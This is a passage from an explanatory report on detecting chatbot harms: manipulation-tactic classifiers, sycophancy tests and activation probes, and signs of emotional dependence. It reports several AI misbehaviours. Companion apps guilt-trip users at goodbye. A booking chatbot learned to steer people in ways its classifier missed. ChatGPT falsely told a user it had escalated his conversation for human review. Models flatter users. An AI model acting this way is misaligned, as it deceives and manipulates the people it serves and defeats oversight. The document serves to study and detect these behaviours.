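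Disagreements about manipulation tactics are easier to resolve, however, than disagreements about emotions. When raters disagree about whether a chatbot is guilt-tripping a user, they usually have the relevant words in front of them, and the developer can settle many cases by writing a more precise definition. Raters can't observe a user's sadness directly, so they can be wrong about it even when they all agree. A tactic classifier therefore avoids the biggest weakness of emotion detectors, which is the gap between the emotion raters perceive and the emotion the user feels.

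A tactic classifier also avoids some of the trouble with dialects, because it mainly analyses the output of one chatbot, while an emotion detector has to handle the writing of millions of users. The company can prompt the chatbot in any language as often as it likes and have fluent speakers check the results.

Few researchers have done this so far. Moore and colleagues left out eight logs that were not in English. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested their system only in English, and they warn that a reply that is manipulative flattery in American English may be ordinary politeness elsewhere. A guilt trip could be just as hard to translate, since "You never visit me" might be a serious reproach in one family and a joke in another.

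### Rare tactics and false alarms

When manipulative tactics are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct ones, as they can with rare emotions. The AI Watchdog classifier caught 87 percent of the scripted dark patterns but also flagged 25 percent of the neutral replies. If 1 reply in 1,000 were manipulative, only about 1 in 280 of its alarms would be correct. A user in an honest conversation would get a warning every four replies on average, and would probably turn the warnings off.

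Unlike an emotion detector, a tactic classifier can be focused on moments when manipulation is common. On the five companion apps where De Freitas and colleagues found manipulative farewells, 37 percent of replies to a goodbye were manipulative. With the same error rates, 68 percent of the classifier's alarms on those replies would be correct. The overseer would have to confirm that those error rates hold for farewells, since the classifier wasn't built to detect manipulative ones.

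A mistaken flag also does less damage when it concerns the chatbot rather than the user. If an emotion detector wrongly flags a user as being in crisis, someone may contact that user or read their private messages, whereas a tactic classifier that wrongly flags a guilt trip leads an engineer to read a harmless reply. The company can also avoid using private conversations by having another model play the user, as De Freitas and colleagues did. But simulated users are less likely to reveal a case like Brooks's, which took three weeks and depended on what he believed.

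### Role-play, honest warnings and lies

A user writing a thriller may ask a chatbot to play a blackmailer. A detector could flag the chatbot's threats and emotional blackmail as manipulation, even though the user asked for them. Emotion detectors make a similar mistake when they attribute the sadness in a scene to the user who wrote it.

Researchers can leave such conversations out. Chu and colleagues cut their Character.AI conversations from 496 to 98 by removing very short transcripts and role-play unrelated to the user's real identity. A company can't safely ignore that much of its traffic, because role-play can stop being only role-play. One user in Moore and colleagues' logs repeatedly engaged in sexual role-play with a chatbot, which then told them they had built "a symbolic consciousness scaffolding".

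Honest advice can also look manipulative. If a user describes chest pain, a good chatbot should tell them to call an ambulance at once because waiting could kill them. That reply stresses a frightening result of not complying, which is close to how Contro and colleagues define the tactic "fear enhancement". Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 91 percent of the conversations that annotators had given this label, but more than half of its flags for the tactic were wrong.

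A lie can be harder to detect, because it may look like good conduct. After Brooks realised that ChatGPT had misled him, he told it to report the conversation to OpenAI. ChatGPT answered that it was escalating the matter and later that the conversation was "marked for human review". It had no ability to do either. Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, found the claims so convincing that he asked the company whether they were true. A classifier with only the transcript would probably have judged that ChatGPT had cooperated and done what Brooks asked. It could have caught the lie if it also had a list of ChatGPT's real functions.

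### Tactics spread over many turns

Some manipulation emerges only across many messages. Suppose a companion chatbot remarks every week or so that the user's sister hasn't called. Each remark is true and sounds sympathetic, but after six months the user has stopped phoning the sister. A classifier that checks one reply at a time would have nothing to flag.

Most of these systems work with little context. The AI Watchdog classifier received only the user's latest message and the chatbot's reply. Moore and colleagues added the three preceding messages, and Chu and colleagues added up to four. Contro and colleagues gave their classifiers whole conversations, but these averaged just over 700 tokens (words or parts of words), while Brooks's transcripts contained more than a million words.

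A longer context would help only if the classifier were told which pattern to look for. An overseer could track how often a companion chatbot mentions the user's relatives and whether the remarks become more negative over the months. But someone would have to think of that pattern first, and tracking it wouldn't show whether the remarks had influenced the user or just reflected what the user had said about them.

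Training could make such slow manipulation more common. If a company penalised every flagged message during training, the chatbot could still learn to steer people in ways the classifier misses, as Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot did.

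## Detecting sycophancy by changing the question

Whether "You did nothing wrong" is flattery or an honest answer depends on what the user did. A classifier that checks only the reply will therefore miss some flattery and flag some honest agreement. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *ELEPHANT* that users also find it hard to judge from a single exchange whether a chatbot is too affirming, partly because people favour evidence for what they already believe.

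Sycophancy is easier to see when an answer changes for a reason that shouldn't matter. A tester can keep the facts of a question fixed, change the user's stated opinion, identity or mood, and measure how much the answer changes.

### A quarrel told from each side

In an invented example, Maya lends her brother Tom £2,000. He books a holiday before paying her back, and she withdraws his invitation to her wedding. A tester describes these events to a chatbot in separate conversations, once as Maya and once as Tom. Both messages end with "Am I the one in the wrong here?"

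| Answer to Maya | Answer to Tom | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Not at fault | At fault | Sides with Maya both times |
| At fault | Not at fault | Sides with Tom both times |
| Not at fault | Not at fault | Sides with whoever is asking |
| At fault | At fault | Blames whoever is asking |

The third row is the sycophantic one. Over many quarrels, the score is:

moral sycophancy = quarrels in which both tellers hear "not at fault" / all quarrels

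Cheng and colleagues calculated this score for 11 models on 1,591 quarrels. They took Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster not at fault, then used GPT-4o to rewrite each story from the other person's side. In 48 percent of the quarrels, on average, the models told both people that they were not at fault. The rate was 15 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22 percent for GPT-5 and 68 percent for Llama-3-8B.

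The test doesn't require anyone to know who was right, because a model that always sides with Tom scores as well as one that always sides with Maya. But a model that blamed everyone would get a perfect score of zero. The models also had to choose between two verdicts, so they couldn't answer that nobody was at fault. And if GPT-4o made the wrongdoer sound more reasonable than the original post did, a different verdict might be justified.

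Testers can use the same method for opinions by asking a question with and without the user's view. Some answers will change by chance, so the tester should also repeat the question unchanged:

unwarranted change = share of answers that switch to the user's view when the user states it − share that switch to that view on a plain repeat

If 30 of 100 answers switch when the user gives a wrong opinion and 4 switch when the same question is repeated, the unwarranted change is 26 points. Answers can vary considerably by chance. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, sent each prompt to four chatbot apps three times. The paired verdicts were classified the same way all three times in 91 percent of cases, but the labels for open-ended replies were the same in only 76 percent.

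An assistant should change its answer when the user has spotted a real mistake, so *SycoBench-600* (2026) tests whether assistants accept correct suggestions as well as whether they resist wrong ones. If the test included only wrong suggestions, a model that never changed its answer would look ideal. The results for seven assistants show that a model that readily changes its answers doesn't necessarily do so when it should.

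### Comparing chatbots with people

ELEPHANT also compares models' replies with human ones. A GPT-4o judge checks whether each reply validates the user's feelings or perspective, whether it avoids clear guidance, and whether it accepts the user's framing of the problem. A model's score for each behavior is its rate minus the human rate. On 3,027 requests for advice, models validated the user in 72 percent of replies, compared with 22 percent for people. Models avoided clear guidance in 84 percent of replies, compared with 21 percent for people, and accepted the user's framing in 88 percent, compared with 60 percent.

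Some of this gap may reflect politeness rather than sycophancy. When a married woman with a baby asked how to be more confident in making friends, the human answer suggested a mother-and-baby group, while DeepSeek first told her that her feelings were normal. That counts as validation, though it is hardly harmful.

A second set of 2,000 posts gives stronger evidence, because Reddit users had judged every poster to be at fault. Models still protected the poster's self-image 46 percentage points more often than the human commenters did, averaged over the three measures. Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception: it validated these posters about as often as people did and accepted their framing less often. The human standard still comes from only one community, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit's verdicts reflect Western and especially American norms.

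The ranking of models also depends on the kind of sycophancy. Gemini was the least sycophantic model in ELEPHANT but the most sycophantic in an earlier test of whether models give in to factual rebuttals. A company may therefore report a low score on one test for a model that flatters people in other ways.

### Tests of 2026 models

Most researchers test models through an API, the interface that software developers use, while the public uses an app. Klem and Peters compared the two using 1,000 of ELEPHANT's at-fault posts and 1,000 of its two-sided quarrels. The table gives the share of sycophantic results across all four of ELEPHANT's measures.

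| Model | Through the API | In the app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

DeepSeek differs from the others mainly because of the two-sided quarrels. It told both people they weren't at fault in 82 percent of quarrels through the API, compared with 43 percent in the app. The apps may contain hidden instructions to be warm or supportive, but the study couldn't identify the cause. An overseer who wants to know what users experience has to test the app itself.

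Testing single replies also misses what happens when a user keeps pushing. In *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a language model played users who each sent five messages, adapting the pressure to the chatbot's replies. In one scenario, a user who is anxious about a performance review wants help to justify manipulating test data. *FIGS* is also a comparison test, because it checks whether the chatbot's position changes when the user adds insistence or distress but no new evidence.

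A judge model found sycophancy in 26 percent of the relevant conversations for Grok 4.6, 27 percent for GPT-6-Astra and 64 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest of the eight models tested. In 94 percent of the failures, the passage the judge cited came after the first reply, so a single-question test would have missed nearly all of them.

These rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because Pulipaka and colleagues built two versions of every scenario and, when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed only one, kept that one. The judge's scores matched human labels about as well as people matched each other, but that agreement was only moderate to good.

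FIGS scores emotional support separately, so it can detect when a fix for sycophancy makes support worse. When Pulipaka and colleagues instructed Gemini 3.8 Flash to put accuracy first, its sycophancy rate fell from 64 to 7 percent. But it ignored, distorted or dismissed what the user had told it in 42 percent of the conversations designed to test support, up from 5.5 percent. A prompt that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth reduced sycophancy to 25 percent with almost no failures of support. The researchers had tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

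Pressure also seems to matter in real conversations. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9 percent of them, but in 25 percent of those about relationships. The rate was 18 percent when users pushed back and 9 percent when they didn't. Part of that difference may arise because one of the classifier's criteria is holding a position when challenged, which a chatbot can fail only if a user challenges it.

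### Warmer models and sad users

Companies often train chatbots to sound warm. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested how this affects the chatbots' answers. They rewrote chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style, keeping the content as close as possible to the original, and trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. Then they asked the original and warm models questions with known answers, covering general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

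The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The researchers then added a sentence about the user to each question. Separately, they added a wrong belief to each question. For example, a user might ask for the capital of France and say they think it is London.

| What the user added | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
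| Admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 |
| A wrong belief about the answer | 11.0 |

Anger and happiness didn't change the gap significantly, so a general measure of how emotional users are would have hidden the effect of sadness.

Retraining alone doesn't explain these errors. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies, the models did about as well as the originals or better. Except for the smallest model, the warm models scored nearly as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a company that relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

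The experiments used models from 2024, and warmth may not always lead to these factual errors. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a training method that made models both warmer and safer, though its safety tests did not measure such errors.

The main lesson for an overseer is that a test can vary the emotion in a message. The tester writes the sadness in, so no software has to guess what anyone feels. If the model answers the same medical question wrongly more often when the user sounds sad, the company has found a fault in its model without flagging any users. The test should also include messages that play down the user's feelings, since "things have been slightly difficult lately" may affect a model differently from "I'm devastated".

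Sadness would still make a poor alarm, because even with sad users, warmth training added only about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions.

### Reading sycophancy inside the model

Researchers have also looked for sycophancy in a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. The simplest method collects activations for sycophantic and honest answers and subtracts one average from the other:

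direction = average activation for sycophantic answers − average activation for honest answers

To score a new answer, the software multiplies each number in its activation by the matching number in the direction and adds the results. In an invented model with only two numbers per activation, the sycophantic average is (3, 1) and the honest average is (1, 2), so the direction is (2, −1). A new answer with activation (2.5, 1) scores 2 × 2.5 − 1 × 1 = 4, which is closer to the sycophantic average's score of 5 than to the honest average's 0. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) uses a related tool, the linear probe, which learns the direction from labelled examples instead of subtracting averages.

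Persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, automate the search. The developer describes a trait in ordinary language, and the software extracts a direction for it (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). The developer can then monitor the trait or push the model away from it.

A detector could use a model's internal signals to distinguish flattery from honest agreement, which often read the same. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, found separate directions in models' activations for sycophantic agreement, sycophantic praise and genuine agreement, and could strengthen or weaken each without affecting the others. A detector for one kind of sycophancy may therefore miss another.

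Adding a direction to a model's activations can show whether that direction influences behaviour. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria et al., 2026) tested this on two models, which chose between two answers to philosophical questions after the user gave an opinion. One direction was built from about 2,000 examples of sycophantic and honest answers. Others came from having the model play roles such as a sceptic or a judge. On Gemma 2 27B, the sceptic direction reduced the share of sycophantic choices by 9.6 percentage points, compared with 8.9 for the direction built from examples. On Qwen 3 32B, however, random directions also reduced sycophancy on average, so part of the effect there may come simply from disturbing the model.

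A direction that changes a model's behaviour isn't necessarily a good detector, and detectors often work poorly on new material. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) trained probes on each of five sycophancy datasets and tested them on the others. The datasets fell into two groups, and probes worked well within a group but poorly across the two. Basing the probes on role-play directions improved the results. But the study used only two small Llama models, and each dataset had 22 to 40 test examples, so one lucky guess could move the accuracy by several points.

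The advantage of probes over reading the text also depends on the model. In *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), probes did 15.2 percentage points better than a text-based method on one small reasoning model and 8.7 points worse on another. Chatbot companies often change the prompts that give their models a personality, and this can shift the probe's readings. According to *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), such a prompt adds a large constant to the model's activations, so a cut-off set with the prompt may be wrong without it.

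An internal signal would be most useful if it appeared before the model gave in. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) includes a conversation in which a model corrects the myth that swimming after a meal causes dangerous cramps, resists three rounds of pushback, then accepts the myth on the fifth turn. The researchers try to predict such reversals early from the model's activations. If the predictions were reliable, a company could use them to check the next reply before sending it. Outside auditors usually couldn't, because they lack access to commercial models' activations.

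### Re-running a flagged conversation

Comparison tests rate a model more easily than they judge a live conversation. Knowing that a model sides with both people in 22 percent of quarrels doesn't show whether it has just flattered a particular user. To find that out, an overseer could run the comparison on the conversation itself:

1. Take a conversation that another detector has flagged, such as the one in which the chatbot called a café plan without rent brilliant.
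2. Write a neutral version that keeps the plan but removes the owner's excitement, his hopes and the fact that the plan is his.
3. Generate ten replies to each version, using the same model, settings and hidden instructions.
4. Count how many replies in each set call the plan ready.

If nine of ten replies to the original approve the plan but only two of ten replies to the neutral version do, his enthusiasm probably changed the verdict. A difference of six against four could easily be chance. The tester should compare the conclusions rather than the tone, because a good chatbot may speak more gently to someone who is upset.

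Asking a neutral version of the question adds new evidence, unlike having a second model read the same transcript. But the answer to the neutral version can still be sycophantic. When Cheng and colleagues rewrote prompts in the third person, GPT-4o's rate of validating at-fault posters fell from 76 to 32 percentage points above the human rate, but its rate of accepting their framing rose from 34 to 41 points above. Rewriting a story in the third person doesn't restore facts the user left out, so a slanted account can produce the same wrong answer in both versions.

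Long conversations are harder to neutralise because the chatbot's earlier replies influence the next one. Anthropic took real conversations in which older Claude models had been sycophantic and gave part of each one to newer models, presenting the earlier replies as the newer models' own. The company considers this a deliberately hard test because Claude tries to stay consistent within a conversation. The newer models were still less sycophantic, but Anthropic couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from its new training data. An overseer re-running a conversation like Allan Brooks's would have to remove weeks of the chatbot's praise as well as Brooks's beliefs, leaving little of the original exchange.

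For some questions, a good answer should take the user's stance into account. If a woman asks whether to leave her husband, a good adviser should consider that she wants to leave. If a chatbot gives her one answer and gives a woman who wants to stay another, it may be flattering them both, or it may be responding appropriately to what each wants. Re-running the conversation without the user's wishes can't show which it is doing, and people who read both answers may disagree.

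## Detecting dependence from behaviour over time

Emotional dependence on a chatbot develops over many messages, whereas flattery or manipulation can occur in a single reply. A man who consults a chatbot before every meal, email and phone call asks what to cook in the same words as someone who rarely uses it. To tell them apart, an overseer has to know whether the man has tried to cut back, what happened if he did, and how he lived before he started using the chatbot.

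### Heavy use, attachment, problematic use and dependence

Researchers often use these terms loosely, so the table gives a working definition and an invented example of each.

| Term | What defines it | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy use | A lot of time or many messages | A translator works with a chatbot seven hours a day and forgets about it at weekends. |
| Attachment | A lasting bond that gives comfort and security | A widower tells his companion app about his day, then goes out to meet friends. |
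| Problematic use | Loss of control, neglect of other priorities, or carrying on despite harm | A student plays interactive stories until 4 am and fails her exams, though she cares about none of the characters. |
| Emotional dependence | Reliance for emotional needs that is hard to reduce and harms or displaces other parts of life | A woman turns to her companion after every argument instead of talking to her husband, and has twice deleted the app and come back. |

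In psychology, attachment requires more than fondness or frequent use. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes four functions of an attachment bond: the person wants to stay close to the other, turns to them for comfort in distress, relies on them as a secure base for exploring the world, and is distressed by separation. A healthy attachment can make someone more independent, so an overseer shouldn't treat it as a harm.

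"Addiction" is a stronger term than any of the four in the table. According to the scoping review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating*, addiction to social chatbots has no official diagnosis, although some researchers have adapted the criteria used for other behavioural addictions.

### What the questionnaires ask

Researchers usually measure dependence by asking people about it. The next table lists the four questionnaires that Phang and colleagues used in their 28-day trial of ChatGPT. They averaged each person's answers to a questionnaire into a single score.

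| Outcome | Questionnaire | Range | What it asks about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | UCLA Loneliness Scale, short form | 1–4 | Feelings such as "I lack companionship" |
| Socialization | Lubben Social Network Scale, short form | 0–5 | How many relatives and friends the person is regularly in touch with |
| Emotional dependence | Affective Dependence Scale, short form | 1–5 | Needing the chatbot and feeling bad without it |
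| Problematic use | Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | 1–5 | Compulsive use that disrupts other parts of life |

PsyPost's *people with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic ai use* describes a scale of problematic use that has items about trying and failing to cut back. The same study also used a questionnaire, with statements such as "I think AI is alive", to measure how far people attribute human qualities to machines. The editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* describes the 15-item AI Attachment Scale, which was tested on 1,259 people and covers emotional closeness, replacing human contact with AI, and moral regard for the AI. Someone who thinks an AI deserves respect could score high on moral regard without depending on it.

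Many dependence scales also mix up emotional and practical reliance, as *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* points out. A programmer who can't finish her work during an outage might report craving and withdrawal, even though she has never told the chatbot how she feels.

*When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* measures loss of control, distress without the companion, relapse and conflict, but warns against treating its score as a clinical threshold or using it to estimate how common dependence is. People may also misjudge their own habits. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) cites a study of students in which 92.9 percent showed companionship-style behaviour in their chat logs, but only 11.8 percent said they used AI for companionship. A broad definition of companionship-style behaviour may explain some of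 the gap.

### The 28-day trial

Phang and colleagues recruited 2,539 people, gave each a ChatGPT account, asked them to use it for at least five minutes a day, and paid $100 to each of the 981 who completed the study.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to the engaging voice, the neutral voice, or text, and to one of three tasks. Some people got a personal topic each day, such as "Help me reflect on my most treasured memory." Others got a practical one, such as how to budget, and the rest could talk about anything. The nine combinations had an average of 109 people each.

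On average, people finished the month less lonely, but they socialised less. An overseer who measured only loneliness would have seen an improvement and missed the decline in socialising.

No design was clearly the safest. After the researchers adjusted for time spent, people in both voice conditions reported less loneliness, dependence and problematic use than text users. But with longer use, neutral-voice users socialised less and reported more problematic use than text users. People given personal topics ended up lonelier but less dependent than those who could choose their topics, and this difference faded with longer use.

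Most people stayed close to the required total of 140 minutes, but a few went far beyond it. The clearest pattern was that the heaviest users socialised less by the end and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. The correlation between time spent and change in socialisation was −0.217, so time accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in that change.

Affective cues in the conversations were a less consistent sign of dependence. They were more common among the heaviest users and among people who were lonelier at the start, but there was no similar pattern among people whose first questionnaires showed more dependence or problematic use. An overseer who looked for emotional messages might therefore find lonely people more easily than dependent ones.

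### Why the trial doesn't show that heavy use caused harm

The researchers assigned the voice and the task at random, but people decided for themselves how long to talk beyond the daily minimum. Those who socialised less at the start used ChatGPT slightly more (*r* = −0.09). After the researchers adjusted for this difference, longer use still predicted less socialising at the end, but the adjustment can't account for events during the month. For example, someone whose partner moves out in the second week may see fewer people and also talk to ChatGPT more.

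Regression to the mean complicates the results further. A person who joins the trial during an unusually quiet week will probably see more people later, whatever the chatbot does. Participants who started with little social contact tended to gain some, and those who started with a lot tended to lose some.

Phang and colleagues also had no group that went without a chatbot, which they list as something they would add. Such a group would allow a simple calculation:

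effect of the chatbot = average change with it − average change without it

Suppose the average socialization score falls by 0.1 among people with a chatbot. If it also falls by 0.1 among people without one, the chatbot had no effect, and the cause may be something else, such as bad weather. If it falls by 0.3 among people without one, the chatbot's effect is −0.1 − (−0.3) = 0.2, which means it helped people stay in touch.

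To find out whether two hours a day is worse than ten minutes, researchers would have to assign the amount of use at random as well.

The trial could also have missed some harm. More than 60 percent of the people recruited didn't finish, and they may have differed from those who did. The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use after a week, so they couldn't detect changes in the first few days. They also note that 28 days may be too short and that assigned topics may have made people's use less emotional than usual.

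### Longer studies and work in progress

A longer study suggests that loneliness and chatbot use may increase each other. Among more than 2,000 adults followed for 12 months, greater use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness, and lonelier people turned to chatbots more. Moen (2026) describes the study in *do ai companions make loneliness worse*, a page published by an app company, and adds that in short experiments, a session with a companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person. A meta-analysis of 21 papers, described in the scoping review of mental health harms, also found that chatbot use and loneliness were linked in both directions.

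If both links are real, loneliness is a poor sign that a chatbot has harmed someone, because many users were lonely before they started using one. The same problem affects a study published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, in which the companion users who confided most had the lowest wellbeing, especially if they had few people to talk to, according to SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026). Confiding in a chatbot may lower wellbeing, but people who were already unhappy may also have had more to confide.

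An experiment by Kirk and colleagues looked for a more specific sign of dependence, wanting a chatbot more while liking it less. *When the market asks no price* reports that 23.4 percent of participants showed this pattern, which resembles how people describe a habit they no longer enjoy. But if wanting and liking each rose or fell at random, about a quarter of people would show the same pattern, so the percentage alone doesn't show that chatbots made anyone dependent.

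Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University want to identify unhealthy relationships with chatbots early enough to intervene. They are examining court documents from cases of alleged harm and developing conversations between chatbots and simulated users (Lindahl, 2026, *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*). Hong Shen, one of the researchers, says attachment "emerges over time" and that the team is looking for the right moment to step in. The team has not yet reported results.

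Court documents can show how a relationship escalated over months, which researchers rarely get to see. But they cover only cases that ended badly, so researchers would also need histories from people who came to no harm. Simulated users make it easy to compare chatbots, but they can't show whether real users lose sleep or stop seeing friends.

### The dispute over attachment and addiction

Psychologists disagree about whether people's bonds with chatbots amount to attachment or addiction. According to Dolan, Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues reviewed 12 studies of chatbots and robots for the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. They concluded that people can form meaningful connections with these systems, but that the studies don't show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. In one of the studies, a survey of students who used the companion app Replika, 90 percent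 reported loneliness and 90 percent felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. Feeling supported fits one function of attachment, but it doesn't show that the students used the app as a secure base or suffered when separated from it.

The review covers work from 2010 to 2025 and isn't presented as exhaustive. The records of the original search had been lost, and each included study had to be checked again. The review concludes that these studies don't establish attachment or addiction, which leaves open whether better studies would.

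According to a Harvard summary, Julian De Freitas, who led the research on companions' replies to goodbyes, argues that attachment theory is the right framework for these relationships. The review *Human-AI attachment* also describes evidence that some AI applications evoke attachment behaviours like those between people. The two sides disagree partly over how many of the four functions a study has to demonstrate.

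*Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) argues for treating intensive chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction. It describes a 30-year-old software developer who began using a chatbot for emotional support. Over several months, her use grew to several hours a day, often late at night. She slept less, withdrew from other people and came to believe that her husband was secretly writing the chatbot's messages. After treatment that included medication, better sleep and less chatbot use, her symptoms gradually went away.

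Her history resembles an addiction in some ways, such as her escalating use and the damage to her life. But Treuer and Incze acknowledge that growing chatbot use can be an early sign of psychosis rather than its cause, and one case can't show which came first. She also felt better during the early months, so a mood detector would probably have recorded an improvement while her dependence was growing.

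A student who fails her exams because she can't stop chatting with an AI needs help whether or not psychologists call it addiction. The term matters more for statistics, because a company that counted every attached user as addicted would greatly overstate the problem.

### Time spent and night use

Total time spent is the easiest signal to collect, since a company needs only the timestamps of a user's messages, but it is imprecise. Suppose a company flagged the 10 percent of users who spent the most time, hoping to find the 10 percent whose social contact fell most. If the two measures were correlated about as strongly as in the trial and both followed a bell curve, about 18 percent of the flags would be right, compared with 10 percent if the company flagged users at random.

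Many of the people wrongly flagged would be benefiting from the chatbot. Psychiatric Times (2026) notes that companions can reduce loneliness in isolated or homebound people. A disabled user may dictate all their letters to a chatbot, and an enthusiast may spend every evening on a novel. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* explains that similar amounts of use can reflect casual enjoyment, occasional reassurance or a central role in managing emotions. Measuring total time would also miss someone who talks for only ten minutes a night but can't sleep without it, or someone who divides their time among three apps.

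Changes in a person's use over time may be more informative than their total use. Phang and colleagues calculated, for each heavy user, whether the daily share of conversations with a given affective cue was rising or falling. Most trends were flat or downward, but a small group of users showed more cues over time. The researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot or something in the users' lives had caused the increase.

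Night use matters because losing sleep is itself a harm. If someone's last message of the night moves from 11 pm to 3 am over three months, while their first message of the morning stays at 7 am, the most they can sleep at night falls from eight hours to four. To detect this, the company would need the user's time zone as well as message times.

The same pattern of night use could come from a new baby, chronic pain or a change of shifts. Even the developer in Treuer and Incze's case was caring for a two-year-old who was often ill. Checking for night use would also miss anyone whose dependence shows during the day, such as the man who consults a chatbot before every phone call.

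### Failed attempts to stop and returns after a goodbye

A failed attempt to stop is more direct evidence of dependence because it shows that the person has trouble cutting back. *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots*, in Neuroscience News, describes a Drexel University study in which teenagers worried that their attachments to companion chatbots were becoming unhealthy and affecting their offline lives. A company could look for users who delete the app, set a time limit or say they want to stop, but soon return or override the limit.

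Flagging users who quit and then return would miss people who have never tried to stop, including those who are happily dependent. It would also miss someone who leaves one companion and starts again with another, unless companies shared their records. Some returns are harmless, as when a user deletes an app to free up storage or cancels a subscription and later finds a discount. The company could reduce these false alarms by asking why the person left, or by looking for several attempts to quit rather than one.

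Returning after a goodbye is a weaker sign. People say "thanks, bye" and then remember another question, and an enthusiastic user may come back an hour later with a new idea. The signal also misses most conversations, since most contain no farewell.

To interpret a user's return after a goodbye, the company needs the text around the goodbye as well as the times. If the companion responds to the goodbye with a guilt trip or hints at a secret, and the user writes back, the cause may be the companion's tactic rather than the user's dependence. A return the next morning, after an ordinary farewell, would be no evidence of manipulation and little evidence of dependence. The overseer would learn more about dependence from a user who repeatedly says they need to sleep or work and returns within minutes, even though the chatbot has simply said goodnight.

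### Withdrawal from other people and later regret

Withdrawal from friends and family is part of the harm that overseers want to prevent, but most of it happens outside the chat. A company could repeat a questionnaire about social contact every few months. It could also count how often users mention other people, but someone may stop mentioning a sister because they now see her every day.

Questionnaires can miss withdrawal in the most isolated users. For example, someone who starts at 0 on the Lubben scale can't score any lower. The scale could also miss a user who still sees friends but no longer confides in them. And it would wrongly flag people who lose contact for other reasons, such as moving to a new city, becoming ill or leaving an abusive partner.

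A follow-up question weeks later, such as "Do you wish you had spent less time with the chatbot?", lets users judge the experience after its appeal has faded. It would miss people who still believe or enjoy what the chatbot tells them. Those who were harmed most may have closed their accounts and never see the question. Others may feel regret without having been manipulated, as they might after an evening of television or a decision that turned out badly despite good advice.

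### What happens after a break

Breaks can show how someone manages without the chatbot. Some have happened by accident, when companies changed or closed their products. Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health* reports that when the companion app Soulmate shut down in 2023, a user called Mike said of losing his chatbot, Anne, "My heart is broken". When Replika removed erotic role-play, users described grief, anger and loss, which *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares to withdrawal. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that even a personality update can cause grief.

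Grief alone doesn't prove dependence, because people also grieve for healthy relationships. The editorial on AI attachment suggests looking instead for a lasting inability to adapt that causes continued distress or disrupts daily life. This is a proposal for research, not an established syndrome. The systematic review *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* also says that the evidence doesn't establish emotional dependency on AI companions as a clinical disorder.

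Researchers could test dependence more directly by asking volunteers to take a two-week break from the chatbot and randomly choosing who starts now and who starts later. They would compare the groups' sleep, mood and social contact during the first two weeks, then check whether people could keep their use lower afterwards. The study would need consent, questionnaires and support for anyone who became distressed. It would miss people who switched to another chatbot or refused to take part, and those who refused might be the most dependent.

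The results could also mislead researchers about people who rely on a chatbot for good reasons. A housebound woman may become lonelier during the break simply because the chatbot had been helping her, much as someone can see badly without glasses and not be addicted to them. To tell helpful reliance from dependence, researchers would have to ask what the chatbot had displaced as well as how much she missed it.

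Companies can't put every user through such a trial, and following people for months creates the same privacy problems as keeping an emotional record. They can, however, ask users directly. BMJ Group's *Experts warn of a generation learning to form emotional bonds* describes a *BMJ* article proposing that clinicians who see a patient with a disturbed mental state begin with a gentle enquiry about problematic chatbot use. A company that noticed weeks of growing night use could similarly ask the user whether they were sleeping and whether they had tried to cut back. Some dependent users would deny having a problem, but a nurse on night shifts could explain her hours before anyone treated her as at risk.
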